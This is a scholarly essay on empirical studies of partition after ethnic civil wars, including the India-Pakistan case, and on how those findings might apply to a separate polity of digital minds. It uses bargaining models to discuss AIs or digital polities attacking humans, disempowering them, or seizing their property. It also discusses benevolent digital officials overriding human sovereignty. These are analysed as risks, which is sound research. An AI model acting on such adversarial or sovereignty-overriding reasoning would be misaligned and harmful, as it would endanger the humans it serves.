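Nicholas Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, tested the theory on 125 civil wars since 1944, of which 21 led to partition. He counted as a partition any outcome that changed both a border and the population on either side of it, even if other states did not recognise it, so his list includes Northern Cyprus as well as Bangladesh. War returned within two years in 5 of the 21 cases with partition (24%) and 27 of the 104 without (26%). Lesser violence continued in 48% of the cases with partition and 54% of those without. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

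Sambanis then allowed for other influences, such as how many people the war had killed or driven from their homes. He estimated that partition after an ethnic war lowered the chance of two years' peace by about 3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 37 points lower to 30 points higher. That range leaves room for partition to do a great deal of good or harm, so it seems fairer to say he did not find an effect in either direction, though he considered the result a strong case against partition theory. He also objected that many wars start because leaders want land or power, which a new border does not change.

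*Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (Chapman and Roeder, 2007) argues that this broad definition mixes up arrangements that work differently. It examines 72 wars from an updated version of Sambanis's list, which it classes as conflicts over whether a group should have its own state. It counts a separation as a partition only if it produced sovereign states that each had diplomatic relations with at least one great power. It classes a ceasefire line with a rebel government behind it as de facto separation, and a region's self-government under the old state's authority as autonomy.

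| Settlement after the war | Violence resumed within two years |
|---|---|
| Sovereign partition | 14% |
| De facto separation | 50% |
| Unitary state | 63% |
| Autonomy | 67% |

Chapman and Roeder attribute the pattern to what each settlement leaves people to fight over. Two sovereign states make few joint decisions, and each has a visible border to defend. An autonomous region has leaders, schools and officials who can rally its people, while the central government still claims authority over them. By this reasoning, a self-governing digital district inside a human state could be more dangerous than either full partition or no separation at all. However, the difference between autonomy and a unitary state was too small to be reliable.

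The 14% failure rate for partition represents one failure, Palestine, in seven cases. If those seven cases were a random sample, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 58%. The rate also does not count wars that began after the two-year limit. India and Pakistan therefore count as a success, as do Ethiopia and Eritrea, which went to war over their border seven years after their earlier war had ended.

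In *Partitioning to Peace* (2008), Carter Johnson returned to Kaufmann's original concern with where people live. He built an index of how completely a partition had separated the groups and applied it to every civil war that ended in partition between 1945 and 2004. Where separation was complete, neither war nor lesser violence returned for at least five years. Incomplete partitions and other ways of ending ethnic wars had worse results.

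In 2009 Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl, in *What's in a Line?*, reran Chapman and Roeder's analysis. They reproduced the result exactly and then changed one thing at a time. When they counted only a return to full civil war, instead of any renewed violence, the estimated benefit of partition fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate also lost significance when they kept only the 39 wars they judged to be about self-determination.

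The estimated benefit of partition depends heavily on the date given to Croatia's partition. Croatia broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991, and many governments had recognised it by early 1992. Serbs in its Krajina region then fought to leave Croatia and lost in 1995. Chapman and Roeder date the partition to 1995, so they count that war as a failure of some other arrangement and the peace that followed as a success for partition. If the partition happened in 1991, a new war followed it almost at once. Correcting the date reduced the estimated benefit by 44%, and it would also double partition's failures from one in seven to two in seven.

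Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl ran their own test on 145 civil wars from 1945 to 1999. They counted any division of a state's territory, recognised or not, as a partition, which gave them 12 clear cases, or up to 22 with the doubtful ones. Partition had no significant effect on whether war returned within two years. It was associated with slightly more war in the clear cases, and slightly less when the doubtful ones were included. When they compared the 12 clear partitions with similar wars that had ended in other ways, partition lowered the chance of peace by about 33 percentage points, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

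| Study | Cases | What counts as partition | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sambanis | 125 wars, 21 partitions | New border and population change, recognised or not | War within two years | No clear effect |
| Chapman and Roeder | 72 wars, 7 partitions | New sovereign states only | Any violence between the same parties within two years | Large benefit |
| Johnson | Wars ending in partition, 1945 to 2004 | Ranked by how fully the groups separated | War or lesser violence within five years | Benefit if separation was complete |
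| Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl | 145 wars, 12 to 22 partitions | Any territorial division, recognised or not | War within two years, including wars with new groups | No clear effect |

The last column depends heavily on the two before it. Chapman and Roeder ask whether the same enemies fight again. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl also count new conflicts that a partition may set off, such as a revolt by a minority left inside the new state. This broader question is better for a society deciding whether to divide, because its members will care about every war that follows. The narrower question is the right one for predicting whether two particular groups will leave each other alone.

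Johnson's result fits Kaufmann's theory best, but complete separation is rare. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl doubt that more than a handful of partitions, if any, have met all the ideal conditions. They cite an index of the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups, which is 0.76 for Ethiopia and 0.65 for Eritrea. Eritrea is therefore nearly as mixed as the country it left, though Bangladesh, at 0.22, is much less mixed than Pakistan, at 0.53.

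They also dispute Johnson's reading of Cyprus. Johnson takes the war of 1974 as evidence that incomplete separation fails, because Greek and Turkish Cypriots had separated only partly in 1964. But Turkey's threat to invade had almost stopped the fighting between the two communities by 1968, even though many people still lived in mixed areas. Fighting resumed in 1974 after officers from Greece staged a coup and Turkey invaded. On this reading, outside powers influenced the violence more than settlement patterns did.

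### Partition follows the deadliest wars

Governments don't choose countries to divide at random. In Chapman and Roeder's data, a typical war that ended in sovereign partition killed about a million people, ten times as many as a typical war that ended in a unitary state. These figures are based on averages of logarithms, so one enormous war does not dominate them. None of the partitioned countries had been a democracy shortly before the war. Peacekeepers were present after 71% of the partitions and 33% of the unitary settlements.

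Raw failure rates are a poor guide to partition's effect because partition tends to follow deadlier wars. If those wars leave more hatred behind, partition will look worse than it is. But if exhausted armies would have stopped fighting anyway, or if peacekeepers rather than the new border kept the peace, partition will look better than it is. Researchers can adjust for deaths and peacekeepers, but not for things nobody recorded, such as how badly each side still wanted to win. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl accept that no study, including their own, has isolated the effect of partition.

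They also left out peaceful divisions such as Czechoslovakia's, which create fewer tensions. This makes sense in a study of whether war returns, but it excludes the cases most like what supporters of a digital polity have in mind. Including them would risk overstating the benefits of separation, because peoples who can agree to separate might have lived together peacefully too.

Some later researchers have studied boundaries inside countries, which are far more numerous. *Together or Separate?* compares Bosnian municipalities that were divided after the war of 1992 to 1995 with others that stayed whole. The divided ones provided 58% more primary schools and 37% more teachers per head. *The Political Boundaries of Ethnic Divisions* finds that redrawing local boundaries along ethnic lines in Indonesia reduced conflict, but that conflict rose where the new units were more polarised. These local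 governments were still under a state, so the findings are better evidence about how well separate institutions serve people than about war between sovereign neighbours.

### From civil war to border war

Critics of partition have long argued that it turns a civil war into an international one. *Keeping the Peace After Secessions* (Tir 2005) examined relations between the breakaway state and what remained of the old one for every secession of the twentieth century. Most secessions left a territorial dispute unresolved, but those disputes were not especially likely to lead to military confrontation. Disputes over ethnic ties to a place were more dangerous than disputes over its economic or strategic value. Peaceful secessions were less likely than violent ones to lead to later conflict.

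This is the most encouraging evidence for separation, because it covers peaceful cases and directly concerns the new border. It also suggests that two polities might be less likely to fight over ice on the Moon than over minds that one regards as its people and the other as property. But digital citizens would need electricity more urgently than most countries need a disputed coalfield, so economic disputes might be more dangerous for them than in Tir's cases.

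Chapman and Roeder tested the same criticism with nearly 40,000 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1886 and 1992. They concluded that states carved from the same country were no more likely than others to get into military disputes with each other. But the estimated risk rises as they narrow the definition of a shared origin. Under the narrowest definition, which covers only the first 25 years after independence, such pairs have about twice the odds of a dispute, though the result falls just short of statistical significance.

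A partition may also encourage violence elsewhere. In *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (2004), James Fearon argues that if great powers support partition once violence reaches a certain level, they give other separatists a reason to start fighting. Kosovo's rebels, for example, may have expected more help because other governments had already accepted the independence of Croatia and Bosnia. Kaufmann replies that civil war is too destructive for people to start one just because someone else's succeeded. The threat of destruction would deter a digital faction less if its members could keep backup copies out of reach. Humans would therefore do well to settle the conditions for a separate polity before any faction uses force to get one.

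### India and Pakistan

The partition of British India in 1947 is the largest case, and both sides can cite it as evidence. Muslims were about a quarter of the population, and many of their leaders feared permanent rule by a Hindu majority, much as humans might fear permanent rule by a digital majority. The Muslim League demanded a separate state.

Britain announced the division of India on 3 June 1947 and left ten weeks later. Cyril Radcliffe, a London barrister who had never been to India, had about five weeks to draw the borders through Punjab and Bengal. Officials published the borders on 17 August, two days after India became independent, so many people had celebrated independence without knowing which country they lived in.

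In Punjab, Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs lived in the same districts, and serious killing had begun there in March. After independence, armed bands emptied villages and attacked trains and columns of refugees. By 1951 about 14.5 million people had moved between the two countries. Estimates of the dead run from about 200,000 to 2 million, because nobody kept a reliable count. VoxDev's *Drawing the line* (2017) notes that researchers know little about when a workable political compromise turns into such a disaster.

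Punjab's Muslims ended up almost completely separated from its Hindus and Sikhs. The Muslim share of the Indian half fell from about 30% to under 2%, and hardly any Hindus or Sikhs remained in the Pakistani half. Hindus and Muslims have not fought a civil war there since, as Kaufmann's theory would predict. But Indian Punjab had a Sikh separatist insurgency in the 1980s and early 1990s. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl link revolts in India's north-east to the arrival of refugees from partition, who displaced local tribes.

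Elsewhere large minorities stayed behind. About 35 million Muslims remained in India, a tenth of its people. Hindus still made up more than a fifth of East Pakistan in 1951, but their share kept falling and is about 8% in present-day Bangladesh.

The two governments also never agreed on Kashmir, which had a Muslim majority and a Hindu ruler who chose India. They fought over it in 1947 and 1948, in 1965 and in 1999. They also fought in 1971, when India helped East Pakistan become Bangladesh. An insurgency began in Indian-administered Kashmir in 1989. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In May 2025, they attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery for four days. The fighting began two weeks after the Pahalgam killings, which had led India to suspend the Indus treaty.

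Moving the conflict to the border seems to have reduced deaths, though nobody knows how many people would have died in an undivided India. Apart from the war of 1971, the wars between India and Pakistan killed thousands of people, far fewer than the massacres of 1947. But the worst possible outcome is much worse than it was then, because either government could now destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons.

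### What carries over to digital minds

Digital minds could avoid the worst of what happened in 1947 because they could cross a border as data, without travelling on roads where they could be ambushed. Negotiators could also spend years drawing the border, rather than the weeks Radcliffe took, if they started early enough.

Humans and digital minds could be separated more completely than any human populations have been. If all digital minds lived in space and all humans on Earth, neither side would have members in the other's territory to be rescued or expelled. Any exceptions, such as uploads who stay with their children, digital nurses in human hospitals and humans who move to the digital polity, would bring back some of that danger. Removing these people would complete the separation, but it would require the kind of compulsion that made the South African homelands illegitimate.

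Distance would also protect human and digital populations less than it protected people in Punjab. The villagers Kaufmann describes feared armed men from the next valley, and moving a few hundred kilometres away would have made them safer. A cyberattack can cross any distance, and a satellite that houses digital citizens is harder to defend than a village.

The statistics are a weaker guide than the individual cases. Researchers studying whether civil war returned after partition had between 7 and 22 cases, depending on the definition, and usually checked whether peace had held after two or five years. A digital population that doubled every year would be 4 times its original size after two years and 32 times after five, so even if peace lasted that long, the neighbours would be very different from those who made it.

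Human populations change slowly compared with digital ones. In 1951 India had nearly five times as many people as Pakistan, which then included Bangladesh. It now has about three and a half times as many as the two together. A population that doubled every year would change the ratio by as much in six months. Generals in Delhi and Karachi could plan for a neighbour much like the one they already had, and people in both countries thought at the same speed. Johnson (2010), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, added the postwar balance of power to his explanation of why some partitions last. No human partition has involved a side whose numbers and speed of thought kept increasing relative to the other's.

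## Whether humans would be safe beside a faster-growing digital polity

Separation would make humans safer in one clear way. Digital citizens who vote only in their own polity cannot use elections to cut human pensions or rewrite human property law, however many copies they make of themselves. They would have to use threats or force, which is riskier and more conspicuous.

Many weak states are safe beside strong ones. Caviola's example is Canada, which the United States could probably conquer but has not invaded since the War of 1812. Under Caviola's scheme, humans could also keep AI systems of their own to design defences and watch for an attack.

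But the United States has not been outgrowing Canada the way a digital polity might outgrow a human one. It had about fourteen times as many people as Canada in 1900 and has about eight times as many now. Borders also failed to protect Kuwait from Iraq in 1990 and Ukraine from Russia in 2022. Human safety would depend on what the digital polity could gain by attacking, and on what humans might do as it grew.

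### Why a deal both sides prefer may fail

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some peaceful bargain would normally leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states sometimes fail to reach such a bargain. One of his explanations is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it and nobody can stop them.

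Suppose humans and digital minds have 100 units of resources to divide now and another 100 later. The winner of a war takes everything that remains, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. Humans would have a 0.8 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.2 chance later, when the digital polity has grown.

A war now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to humans and 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30 to the digital side. That adds up to 180, but there are 200 units to share, so both sides would prefer a peaceful split that gave humans 160 and digital minds 40.

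The digital side cannot credibly promise that split. It can let humans have all 100 units now, but by the later period it could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war. It would not settle for less than that, so humans could get at most 30. The best peace it can credibly offer humans is therefore worth 100 + 30 = 130, which is less than the 150 they expect from striking first, so they strike.

Nobody in this example is malicious or mistaken about the other side. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an attack later. Humans might go to war to avoid ever-worsening terms for energy and sunlight, even if they were certain that their digital neighbours would never invade.

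If humans' later chance of winning is instead 0.5, peace can hold. The digital side could expect only 40 from a later war, so it would concede up to 60, and peace would be worth up to 160 to humans. Humans would still have to bargain well, because they need at least 50 of the later units to make waiting worthwhile, and a neighbour that could dictate terms would leave them only the 40 they could expect from fighting.

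*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than peace would save. In the example, the value of war to the digital side rises by 40, from 30 now to 70 later, while peace saves only 20. If the digital side's later chance of winning were 0.5, the value would rise by only 10, which is less than peace saves.

Powell also considers patient states that divide resources indefinitely, and assumes that war would destroy a fraction *d* of everything. War follows if one side's chance of winning falls by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) between one bargain and the next. If war would destroy 10% of everything, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 30%, the fall must exceed about 43 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough.

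A war against a digital population might destroy very little of economic value. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population ruins a country's economy, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can keep the hardware and put it to work. A human government could therefore kill a million digital citizens and have their data centres running again within a week. By Powell's rule, a smaller shift in power can start a war when the war would destroy less.

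Fearon applies the argument to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep the promise. He doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, though he thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. The example of humans and digital minds likewise describes an incentive and is not a forecast. It also leaves out conscience, which would lead a human government that cared about digital lives to count killing them as a loss far greater than 10.

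### What could keep the peace

Changes to the example show what would make waiting worthwhile for humans.

| Change to the example | War now | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 130 | Humans attack |
| Humans' later chance of winning is 0.4 | 150 | 150 | Humans are indifferent |
| Humans' later chance of winning is 0.5 | 150 | 160 | Peace can hold |
| An enforcer guarantees humans 60 later | 150 | 160 | Peace can hold |
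| War costs each side 25 | 135 | 145 | Peace can hold |

Slower digital growth would keep humans' later chances higher. Powell's rule depends on how far power moves between bargains, so frequent renegotiation would also help. If human legislatures needed two years to approve each new treaty, power could shift a long way before they finished. Human-owned AI could have the same effect as slower digital growth if it stayed loyal and expanded as fast as the digital polity.

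To enforce the deal, the penalty for breaking it has to exceed the gain. If humans were guaranteed 60 of the later units, the digital side would keep 40, but it could expect 70 from a war. A treaty bot or a deposit would therefore have to impose a penalty of more than 30. The gain from breaking the deal would grow with the digital polity, so a deposit that was large enough in the first year might be trivial by the tenth.

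Mutual dependence helps keep the peace by increasing what each side would lose in a war. In the example, peace can hold if humans' losses from fighting now and the digital side's losses from fighting later add up to at least 40. It therefore matters whether the digital side still needs humans in the later period. If it has replaced human suppliers by then and would lose nothing by fighting, humans' losses from a war now would have to reach 40 to deter humans from attacking.

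Fearon describes another possibility, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength to avoid attack. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A digital polity could similarly give humans control of a share of each new power station and chip factory.

Concessions in the other direction can be dangerous. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland. Finland refused, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. A human government might fight over a single chip factory for the same reason, if whoever held it would have an advantage in every later negotiation.

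Inspections would help prevent wars that start because one side misjudges the other's strength. Fearon notes that states often hide or exaggerate their strength, and the other side then bargains too hard. Japan, for example, hid its military capabilities from Russia before their war of 1904. But accurate information does not solve a commitment problem, in which the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its power later. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after it became more certain of what Hitler wanted and so knew that it was unwilling to satisfy him. If an inspector accurately reported that the digital polity would be ten times stronger in three years, humans might attack sooner.

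Staying armed during peace also costs money. Powell observes that a state may choose war if arming forever against a threat would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose humans' later chance of winning is 0.5, but they must spend 15 on defence over the two periods. The most they can get from peace then falls from 160 to 145, and attacking becomes worthwhile again.

### Racing to grow

A race to grow may be a more likely danger than an early attack. Bostrom and Shulman think two societies might compete this way until one is overwhelmingly stronger. The unclaimed resources in space make such a race more likely. The winner would lose little by coercing the other society, so coercion would become more attractive.

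Suppose that in the later period the digital side would have a 0.99 chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of 1 unit by fighting. It could expect a net gain of 98 of the 100 units from war, so humans would get at most 2 in a peaceful settlement. Humans would lose almost everything still in dispute even without a war, so early years of calm would be weak evidence of their long-term safety.

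Caviola's division of territory would make this race very hard for humans to win, because it gives humans Earth and the digital polity nearly all the Sun's energy. Humans could try to keep up by building huge numbers of AI workers on Earth. If those workers turned out to be digital minds, the neighbouring polity might see them as captives and therefore have a reason to intervene.

Humans might also fight each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to human states competing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and concludes that war is a significant risk before one of them succeeds. A human state that sold land and power stations to a digital polity could also risk war with human rivals who feared the alliance.

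### Wars in digital time

Even a friendly digital polity might become dangerous sooner than humans expected if, as Bostrom and Shulman fear, its upheavals followed digital time.

Suppose war has a 1% chance of breaking out in each year that digital citizens experience, and they live 100 times faster than humans. The chance of a calendar year without war is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of war is about 63%.

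| Risk of war per experienced year | Per calendar year at human speed | At 100 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar calculation on Econlib, an economics website, in a 2016 exchange with Hanson about *The Age of Em*. Caplan supposed that each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, and concluded that the risk per calendar year would be around 40%. This assumes about 100 generations in a year. At a thousand times human speed, which Hanson treats as typical for emulations, a year would hold about 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk would be about 18%. Even at that lower rate, a seizure within fifty years would be almost certain.

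The calculation probably overstates the danger, because not everything that leads to war would speed up. Digital generals could draw up plans within minutes, but they would still have to wait for factories to build missiles and for rockets to cross space. If one of the two governments is human, many crises will also unfold at human speed.

Some neighbours are also much safer than others, and a single average risk hides this. Suppose the digital polity is equally likely to be entirely peaceful or to carry a 2% risk of war per experienced year. The average risk is still 1%, but at 100 times human speed the chance of war in the first calendar year is 43%, compared with 63% if the risk were known to be 1%. After a year without war, humans could be about 88% confident that their neighbour was the peaceful kind, unless a hostile one would wait until it was stronger.

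Even after these corrections, the standard is very demanding. If the digital neighbours lived 100 times faster than humans, an 80-year human life would span 8,000 years of digital history, longer than any human state has existed. For humans to have a 90% chance of avoiding war throughout that life, the risk would have to stay below about 1 in 76,000 per year the neighbours experienced.

### Resources that humans use inefficiently

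Caviola's worry about super-beneficiaries is that a digital polity might take human resources out of benevolence rather than rivalry. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a human needs as much energy as 120 digital minds, so the energy supply of 10 million humans could support another 1.2 billion digital citizens.

The digital polity could gain those resources without force. It could pay humans to have fewer children, or buy their land one farm at a time, and its members could believe they were being generous.

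Human history gives some grounds for the worry. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued in 1758 that crowded European nations could lawfully settle land in America that its inhabitants made no regular use of. Colonists used such arguments to take land from peoples who were using it, though not for European-style farming. A digital official might reason in much the same way about a forest or a golf course.

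Caviola suggests that digital minds might leave humans alone because they could feel loyal to them as ancestors, value them as people value rare species, or respect existing rights for their own sake. A digital polity would lose little by leaving humans alone once it had the resources of the solar system, so a benevolent one might be most tempted to interfere in the early decades, before it had much beyond Earth.

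A border would probably make humans safer. Within one state, moving resources from humans to digital minds would be ordinary redistribution, which governments already do through taxes. Between two states, it would require pressure on a foreign government, and many people who support high taxes at home would hesitate to invade a rich neighbour to redistribute its wealth. But this protection depends on digital minds respecting sovereignty even when they believe ignoring it would do more good.

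### Protection through shared property law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson looks for safety in closer ties between humans and robots. He compares humans among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need a country that respects their savings. He thinks it matters more that robots keep the peace with humans by the same law they use among themselves than that they share human values.

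If emulations' property depends on the same courts and banks as human property, robbing humans would put emulations' property at risk too. An emulation that had saved for centuries of retirement would have reason to fear being robbed next. Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* that many emulations will retire to slow, cheap hardware and, like humans, depend on the stability of a society that runs much faster than they do. Those retirees would be natural allies for humans. Hanson expects humans' share of total wealth to fall while the amount they own rises quickly. He recommends integrating the institutions of humans and emulations.

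Full separation makes humans foreigners in the digital economy, and a government can take foreigners' property with much less alarm among its own citizens than if it took theirs. When Mexico nationalised the assets of foreign oil companies in 1938, the move was popular at home and didn't lead Mexicans to expect that they would lose their own houses. If digital law put human assets in a separate category, a digital parliament could confiscate them without touching any digital bank account.

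Caplan doubts that shared institutions would be enough. Besides his argument from speed, he argued on Econlib that emulations would develop their own identity and social networks within a few of their own generations, which could lead to genocidal conflict. He also points out that humans would be exposed because they would be vastly outnumbered, hold most of the wealth and contribute only capital to the economy. Rich minorities of that kind have sometimes kept their property for centuries, as many English landowners did, and sometimes lost everything, as Russian landowners did after 1917.

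Caplan thinks the danger to humans depends on the psychology of the digital minds. If AIs had robot-like minds, he would expect humans to stay in charge of politics and business. He fears emulations that have ordinary human feelings, including resentment of people who live off the emulations' work.

Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". He expects the age of emulations to last only a year or two of human time and says he can predict little about what follows. This answers the charge that he was too reassuring, but it does not rebut Caplan's estimate of the risk. A year or two of safety would be of little use to humans who had given up their jobs and planned to live on their investments.

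Caplan's point about separate identities also counts against separation. Two populations with different schools, elections and courts would probably grow apart faster than two that shared them. Hanson's hope depends partly on emulations keeping direct social ties to humans, and a strict border would cut many of those ties in the first generation.

### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, offer another argument for keeping the two sides connected. They consider AIs, conscious or not, that have their own goals, and represent the choice between war and peace as a game. Each side can either attack, trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

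| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AIs get the most in total if both stay peaceful. But attacking is better for humans whatever the AIs do. If the AIs are peaceful, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is also better for the AIs in either case, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off than if they had stayed peaceful.

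A promise not to attack would not be enough to keep humans safe, because nobody could enforce it. If AIs broke the agreement and destroyed human society, no court would be left to hear the case. A peace treaty between the two polities has the same weakness unless an enforcer, such as a treaty bot, can survive the breach and punish it.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that protecting AIs from deletion or unwanted changes to their goals would reliably prevent war. Such rights make AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so AIs have reason to expect that humans will eventually withdraw them. The rights may also fail because the payoffs are too small. AIs must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying humans to fighting them, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to ignoring AIs. If a one-sided attack brings a payoff of 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to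 satisfy both.

One proposal for keeping humans safe is to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A court cannot enforce a promise not to start a war, but it can enforce the sale of a vaccine design in return for computing time. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5 and the seller gets 0, so neither side risks trading and each gets 1. With a court, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, while an honest trade brings each side 3.

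Small gains from trade could eventually outweigh the gain from attacking. If a successful surprise attack brings 2,000 more than mutual peace, and each trade leaves both sides 2 better off, the prospect of more than a thousand trades is worth more than the attack. Humans and AIs might make billions of trades. Peace still requires some trust, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too.

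Salib and Goldstein's argument weakens as AIs become more powerful. They limit it to moderately powerful AIs, which could hurt humans but could not be sure of defeating them. An AI that could reliably overpower humans might need nothing from them. A digital polity that kept growing could go from moderate to overwhelming power within a few years.

Some expect trade to stay worthwhile for longer than many people think, even if AIs become better than humans at everything. A digital engineer who earns 1,000 an hour designing reactors loses money by inspecting pipes if a human would do it for 50 an hour. But if another copy of the engineer costs 5 an hour to run, the digital polity can make one to inspect the pipes, and the human inspector would have to work for less than 5. Humans would then trade mainly in what they own, such as land and power stations, which a strong neighbour could seize.

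### Separate elections and a joint economy

The best defense of separation is that it need not cut these ties. Neither Hanson's argument nor Salib and Goldstein's requires humans and digital minds to vote together. Salib and Goldstein think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary for keeping the peace. Caviola's scheme already allows visits, work and trade across the border. Two polities could hold separate elections while sharing commercial courts and owning property in each other's territory.

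Sharing a government could also leave human property less secure. The protection Hanson describes works only while the law protects owners, and a digital majority in a shared state could legally change that law. Fast-running legislators would also have many more chances to do so each calendar year, so Caplan's argument from speed applies to a shared legislature as well as to a neighbouring army. With separate governments, digital legislators could rewrite only their own law, so humans would at least keep what they owned at home.

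A border could also help humans stay out of conflicts between digital minds. If two factions of emulations fought a civil war, humans in a shared state would be subject to wartime laws, debts and conscription, while a neutral human state might avoid most of these. Sharing a power grid would give the digital state a reason to keep the peace with humans, but would also make it harder for humans to stay out of its wars.

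Humans' safety would depend more on how they held their assets than on how much the two polities traded. Human savings kept in special accounts for foreigners would be easy to confiscate. If human pensioners and retired emulations owned shares in the same investment funds, a digital government could not raid the funds without robbing its own voters. This would give it a reason for restraint as long as the retired emulations kept their votes.
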